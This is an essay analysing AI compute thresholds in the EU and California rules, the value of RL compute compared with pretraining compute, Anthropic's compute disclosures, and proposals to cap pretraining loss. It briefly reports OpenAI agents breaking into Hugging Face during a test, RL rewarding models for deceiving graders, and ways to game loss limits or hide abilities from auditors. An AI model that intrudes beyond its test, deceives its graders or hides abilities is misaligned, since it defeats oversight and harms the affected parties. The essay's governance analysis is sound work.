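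At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses outside estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about a million times more RL compute.

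All this is consistent with o1 having improved a lot for little additional compute. If a developer raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute grows by about 9%. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that the two steps produce about the same improvement, but the second takes 100 times as many additional FLOP.

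Ord's figures imply a rough break-even point. They make one tenfold increase in pretraining worth three tenfold increases in RL. When each tenfold increase brings the same gain, the value of one more FLOP falls in proportion to how many the developer has already spent, so:

value of an extra RL FLOP ÷ value of an extra pretraining FLOP ≈ ⅓ × (pretraining compute ÷ RL compute)

By Ord's estimate, when RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, an extra FLOP of RL is worth about 33 times as much as an extra FLOP of pretraining. The two are worth the same when RL reaches a third of pretraining. When RL matches pretraining, as xAI claimed it did for Grok 4, an extra FLOP of RL is worth only a third as much. Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which puts the break-even point at equal compute or beyond. Both estimates imply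 that RL's advantage was very large for o1 and had shrunk a great deal by the time RL matched pretraining.

These numbers are uncertain because Ord's slopes come mainly from one mathematics contest, on which no score can exceed 100%, and because the conversion to pretraining multiplies several rough estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. The calculation also holds the training recipe fixed, whereas better tasks or algorithms would increase the capability gained per FLOP.

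### Whether the advantage has lasted

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon end. RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while total training compute at the frontier grew about fourfold a year. RL compute can't exceed the total, so Epoch expected it to reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year and then slow to the fourfold rate. Epoch thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well. A shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth sooner, and nobody knew how well RL training would carry over to work outside mathematics and coding.

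xAI's claim about Grok 4 suggests that one company got there within months. Few developers have published such a ratio, so the forecast is hard to check directly.

Capability growth hasn't slowed so far, with the top score on Epoch AI's index rising by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Some of the later gains still came without better pretraining. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 6 points above o3 even though GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's.

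More recently, the coding-agent company Cognition applied more RL to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already undergone a great deal of it. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that scores rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode and from 68.5% to 73.0% on DeepSWE, both coding benchmarks. This is good evidence that RL can still improve a heavily trained model, but without a compute figure, we can't tell whether the improvement took little compute.

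Pretraining has been improving faster since early 2026, which makes it harder to isolate what RL adds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Reducing loss to that level from o3's 0.902 would take more than six years at the old rate and about eleven months at the new one.

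OpenAI's recent models have therefore had both better pretraining and more post-training, so the simple comparison that worked for GPT-4o and o1 no longer applies. The drop in loss fits Epoch's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger training runs after GPT-5, but it could equally come from better data or methods at the same compute.

Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and METR's two trend lines are based on only 13 models. The known tokenizer change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

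If the curve is misleadingly flat before 2026, OpenAI's pretraining improved more in those years than the losses suggest, and RL explains less of the capability gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 would probably still hold, because their identical losses point to a shared base model even if the test measures that model's quality poorly.

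## Whether the disclosures show that thresholds miss capable models

Compute thresholds miss some capable models, but not because they exclude RL. California's count includes RL, yet Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less compute than the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The most likely reason is that developers now get more capability from each FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist has made the only current proposal that focuses mainly on pretraining, a limit that labs would adopt among themselves.

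### The argument and where it fails

The argument that RL has undermined the thresholds runs as follows:

1. RL now takes a substantial amount of compute.
2. RL makes models more capable.
3. The thresholds count only pretraining.
4. So the thresholds miss models whose capability comes from RL.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made an early version of this case in January 2025, before xAI or OpenAI had said anything about RL compute for Grok 4 or o3. Caputo argued that regulators could track pretraining because it needed scarce chips and energy, few companies could afford it, and scaling laws roughly predicted the results of a run. He used the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability developers could reach by scaling pretraining alone. If other methods carried progress past that frontier, many more companies might build leading models, and regulators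 could no longer rely on watching a handful of firms.

The EU AI Act's preamble already gave "cumulative" a broad meaning, which the Commission's guidelines later confirmed, so officials didn't have to stretch the words "cumulative compute" to cover RL. California's law names RL explicitly. Caputo had thought that, without such a stretch, the EU's 10^25 cutoff might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. That concern does hold for inference compute, which reasoning models use heavily and which none of these rules count.

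The claim that RL takes substantial compute is also in tension with the conclusion that thresholds miss capable models, because under a cumulative count a large RL run moves a model towards the threshold. RL that uses little compute is harder for a regulator to deal with, because it can add a lot of capability while barely changing the total.

### When counting RL changes the result

Let P be a model's pretraining compute, r its RL compute as a multiple of P, and T the threshold. A rule that counts only pretraining covers the model if P is greater than T. A cumulative rule covers it if P × (1 + r) is greater than T. Leaving aside other post-training, the two rules disagree only when:

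T ÷ (1 + r) < P ≤ T

For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that gives these ranges:

| RL compute relative to pretraining (r) | Pretraining compute at which counting RL matters | How much sooner a developer crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 13 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 6 months |
| 4 | 2 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 14 months |

The last column assumes that the developer quadruples its pretraining compute every year, close to the rate that Epoch AI gives for leading models. The ranges for California's threshold are ten times as large.

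DeepSeek's GPU-hours imply a ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute of about 0.05 for R1. Including reinforcement learning would therefore raise the compute count by about 5%, well within the 30% error that the Commission accepts in developers' estimates. xAI seemed to claim a ratio of 1 for Grok 4. No developer has reported a ratio of 4, but at that level a rule that counts only pretraining would ignore 80% of the training compute.

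R1 is under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP whether or not its RL compute is counted. Its base model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and RL brought the total to 3.5 × 10^24 at most. DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on RL as on pretraining to reach the threshold. Yet R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's capability index, so the threshold does miss a capable model. To cover a model like this, the Commission would have to use its power to designate it individually.

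Grok 4 is harder to classify because xAI gave no pretraining figure in FLOP. If its RL compute matched its pretraining compute, counting RL would change its status under California's threshold only if pretraining took between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

### Why a complete count can still mislead

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind made a stronger argument in 2025. They accepted that a rule can add post-training compute to pretraining compute, but argued that a plain total would understate what a model could do, because a FLOP of reasoning training had recently added much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. If that advantage persisted at larger scales, a developer could stay far below a threshold and still produce a model that exceeded the capabilities lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

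The condition matters because Toby Ord's estimates imply that the advantage shrinks and then reverses as RL grows. If so, the plain sum would be most misleading for models like o1 and R1, which had little RL, and less misleading for models like Grok 4.

Their other objection concerns compute that never enters the total:

- **Teacher models.** In distillation, rules typically count only the student's training and leave out the compute for training and running the teacher. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, from a larger one called Behemoth.
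- **Synthetic data.** Generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pretraining budget. The EU counts this kind of compute, but developers also use models to filter data and to build whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and grading rules. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, did the latter.
- **Reward models.** A lab may generate millions of responses to train the model that grades RL attempts. OpenAI researchers credited graders of this kind for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.
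- **Tools.** A model with a web browser or a coding environment can do more than the same model without one, and adding the tools takes no training compute at all.

Researchers at Epoch and DeepMind doubted that regulators could fix these problems by adjusting the threshold from time to time. Adjustments would work if the only change were more efficient pretraining, but the training process itself was changing, and nobody understood how its parts combined.

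They still saw a use for compute thresholds, for much the same practical reasons as Heim and Koessler. The most capable models would probably still come from the developers that spent the most on compute. A threshold used only as a first filter needn't predict capability accurately, since testing will clear any harmless models it catches.

That defence doesn't hold for a filter that misses the most capable models. This problem seemed remote in 2025 because outsiders mostly assumed that leading models were well above 10^26 FLOP or soon would be. Anthropic's figures made it seem much less remote.

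### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, quotes him in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) as saying that this applies to most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN adds that some used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, and that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes RL.

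McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. He said much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms, and he expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grew little. He also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

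McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most labs because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he conceded that it can't see their data. He expected the change to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train and so are already above the European threshold.

The disclosures are the best evidence yet that a compute threshold can miss capable models. They also contradict the usual explanation, which is that thresholds miss these models because they leave out RL compute. California's definition includes RL, and the models' totals are still below its threshold.

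McCandlish also mentioned a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家 reports him as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and contrasted the law with a broader bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed. The incident shows a gap in the law more clearly than a problem with the compute threshold, because a law can fail to cover an incident through the duties it imposes as well as through its definition of covered models. McCandlish's compute figures are also for Claude, not for the OpenAI agents involved.

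Nesov argues that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below that level would then be earlier versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8. If he is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models and misses the next tier. However, his figures are guesses, and he previously estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

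The disclosure may matter more for international agreements than for domestic law. backslashN points out that some proposals depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model takes less compute, it is easier to train in an unmonitored cluster. Nesov replies that this depends on where dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

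### The objection to a lower threshold

Anthropic's preferred number had drawn criticism before McCandlish explained it. In October, a draft federal bill written by the company leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's existing policy framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

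David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft AI safety bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates attacked the same draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes.

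Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large labs could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

McCandlish's statement four days later undercut the 10^27 figure. That figure may be right for some companies' largest models, but a threshold anywhere near it would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sacks's concern about startups is more persuasive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million in 2024, and many startups can raise that much. However, IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as a threshold for large developers, so the effect on startups depends on how the final bill defines "large" and whether that definition is updated as costs fall.

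### Limits on pretraining loss

The original argument largely holds only for Pachocki's proposal. In the November essay that disclosed OpenAI's pretraining losses, he suggested that developers agree on "common limits" and cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Pachocki bases the limits on perplexity (another way of stating pretraining loss) "and other measurements". He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

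A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies in the same way if a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who called loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason. A loss limit would address the efficiency gains that McCandlish described, but pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens in RL.

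A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876. It would have allowed OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, although both scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

Pachocki acknowledged this weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists it among four difficulties he raised: labs' losses are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

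Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Capping pretraining alone would give labs a reason to push RL harder. "That may be a more dangerous path," he said, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). RL can reward a model for deceiving its grader as well as for doing the task, so capability gained this way may be harder to trust. Lorica notes that Kaplan was also concerned that labs could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

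Larsen and his co-authors, from the AI Futures Project, share both concerns but support the proposal. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. Unused algorithmic improvements would also build up during the pause, and someone could steal them, or a lab that broke the agreement could catch up quickly. They consider the limit incomplete but worth having, because it would buy time and labs could add limits on post-training later. They would favour it much more strongly if it also restricted that buildup of algorithmic improvements.

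Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect someone would notice such a blatant trick, but a subtler one might keep a developer within a limit. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to reveal abilities the developer has hidden. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would deal with the problem of comparing labs. Kaplan's post also proposes outside evaluators, according to The Rupture Brief.

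### Comparing the remedies

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is the simplest change, and it does more than any refinement of how RL is counted. Even a pretraining-only threshold of 10^25 would cover every model that a cumulative threshold of 10^26 covers, unless its RL took more than nine times as much compute as its pretraining. But R1 would still fall below the lower threshold, and efficiency gains would gradually offset the reduction. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, as Nesov guesses they did in 2026, two such improvements would offset almost all of the tenfold reduction.

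No single weight on RL compute would correct for the difference in value between RL and pretraining FLOP. Matching o1's gain over GPT-4o would have taken about 35 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If o1's RL took 10% as much compute as that pretraining, each RL FLOP was worth about 340 pretraining FLOP, and if it took 1%, about 3,400. Both numbers are too high for RL alone, because part of the gain came from longer reasoning. Ord estimates that once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, an extra RL FLOP is worth only a third of a pretraining FLOP.

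A weight based on how much a model learns would instead count RL compute for less than pretraining compute. Ord estimates, in an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. A regulator would have to choose between these weights without good data, and developers would then have a reason to argue over which parts of their training were RL.

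Capability tests can detect what a model is able to do, whether the ability came from RL, a teacher model or a set of tools. Epoch AI and DeepMind's writers recommend combining them with compute measures. The federal order of June 2026 already relies on classified cyber benchmarks, though participation is voluntary. Tests can't entirely replace a threshold, because they can't be run until a model exists, developers can tune their models to them, and a regulator still has to decide which of thousands of models to examine.

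The remaining option is to regulate developers as whole organisations, which Epoch AI and DeepMind's writers suggest would avoid disputes over which compute belongs to which model. If a company's total AI spending determined its duties, spending on teacher models, reward models and experiments would all count, and a high enough spending threshold would exempt the startups Sacks worries about. Anthropic's proposal partly takes this approach by combining a lower compute threshold with a condition on the developer's size.

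Organisation-level rules would work least well when one company builds on another's model. Cognition, for example, improved Kimi K3 with additional RL without paying for the original pretraining. A company doing this could produce a very capable model while spending much less than the original developer, so a regulator would need capability tests to find the model.
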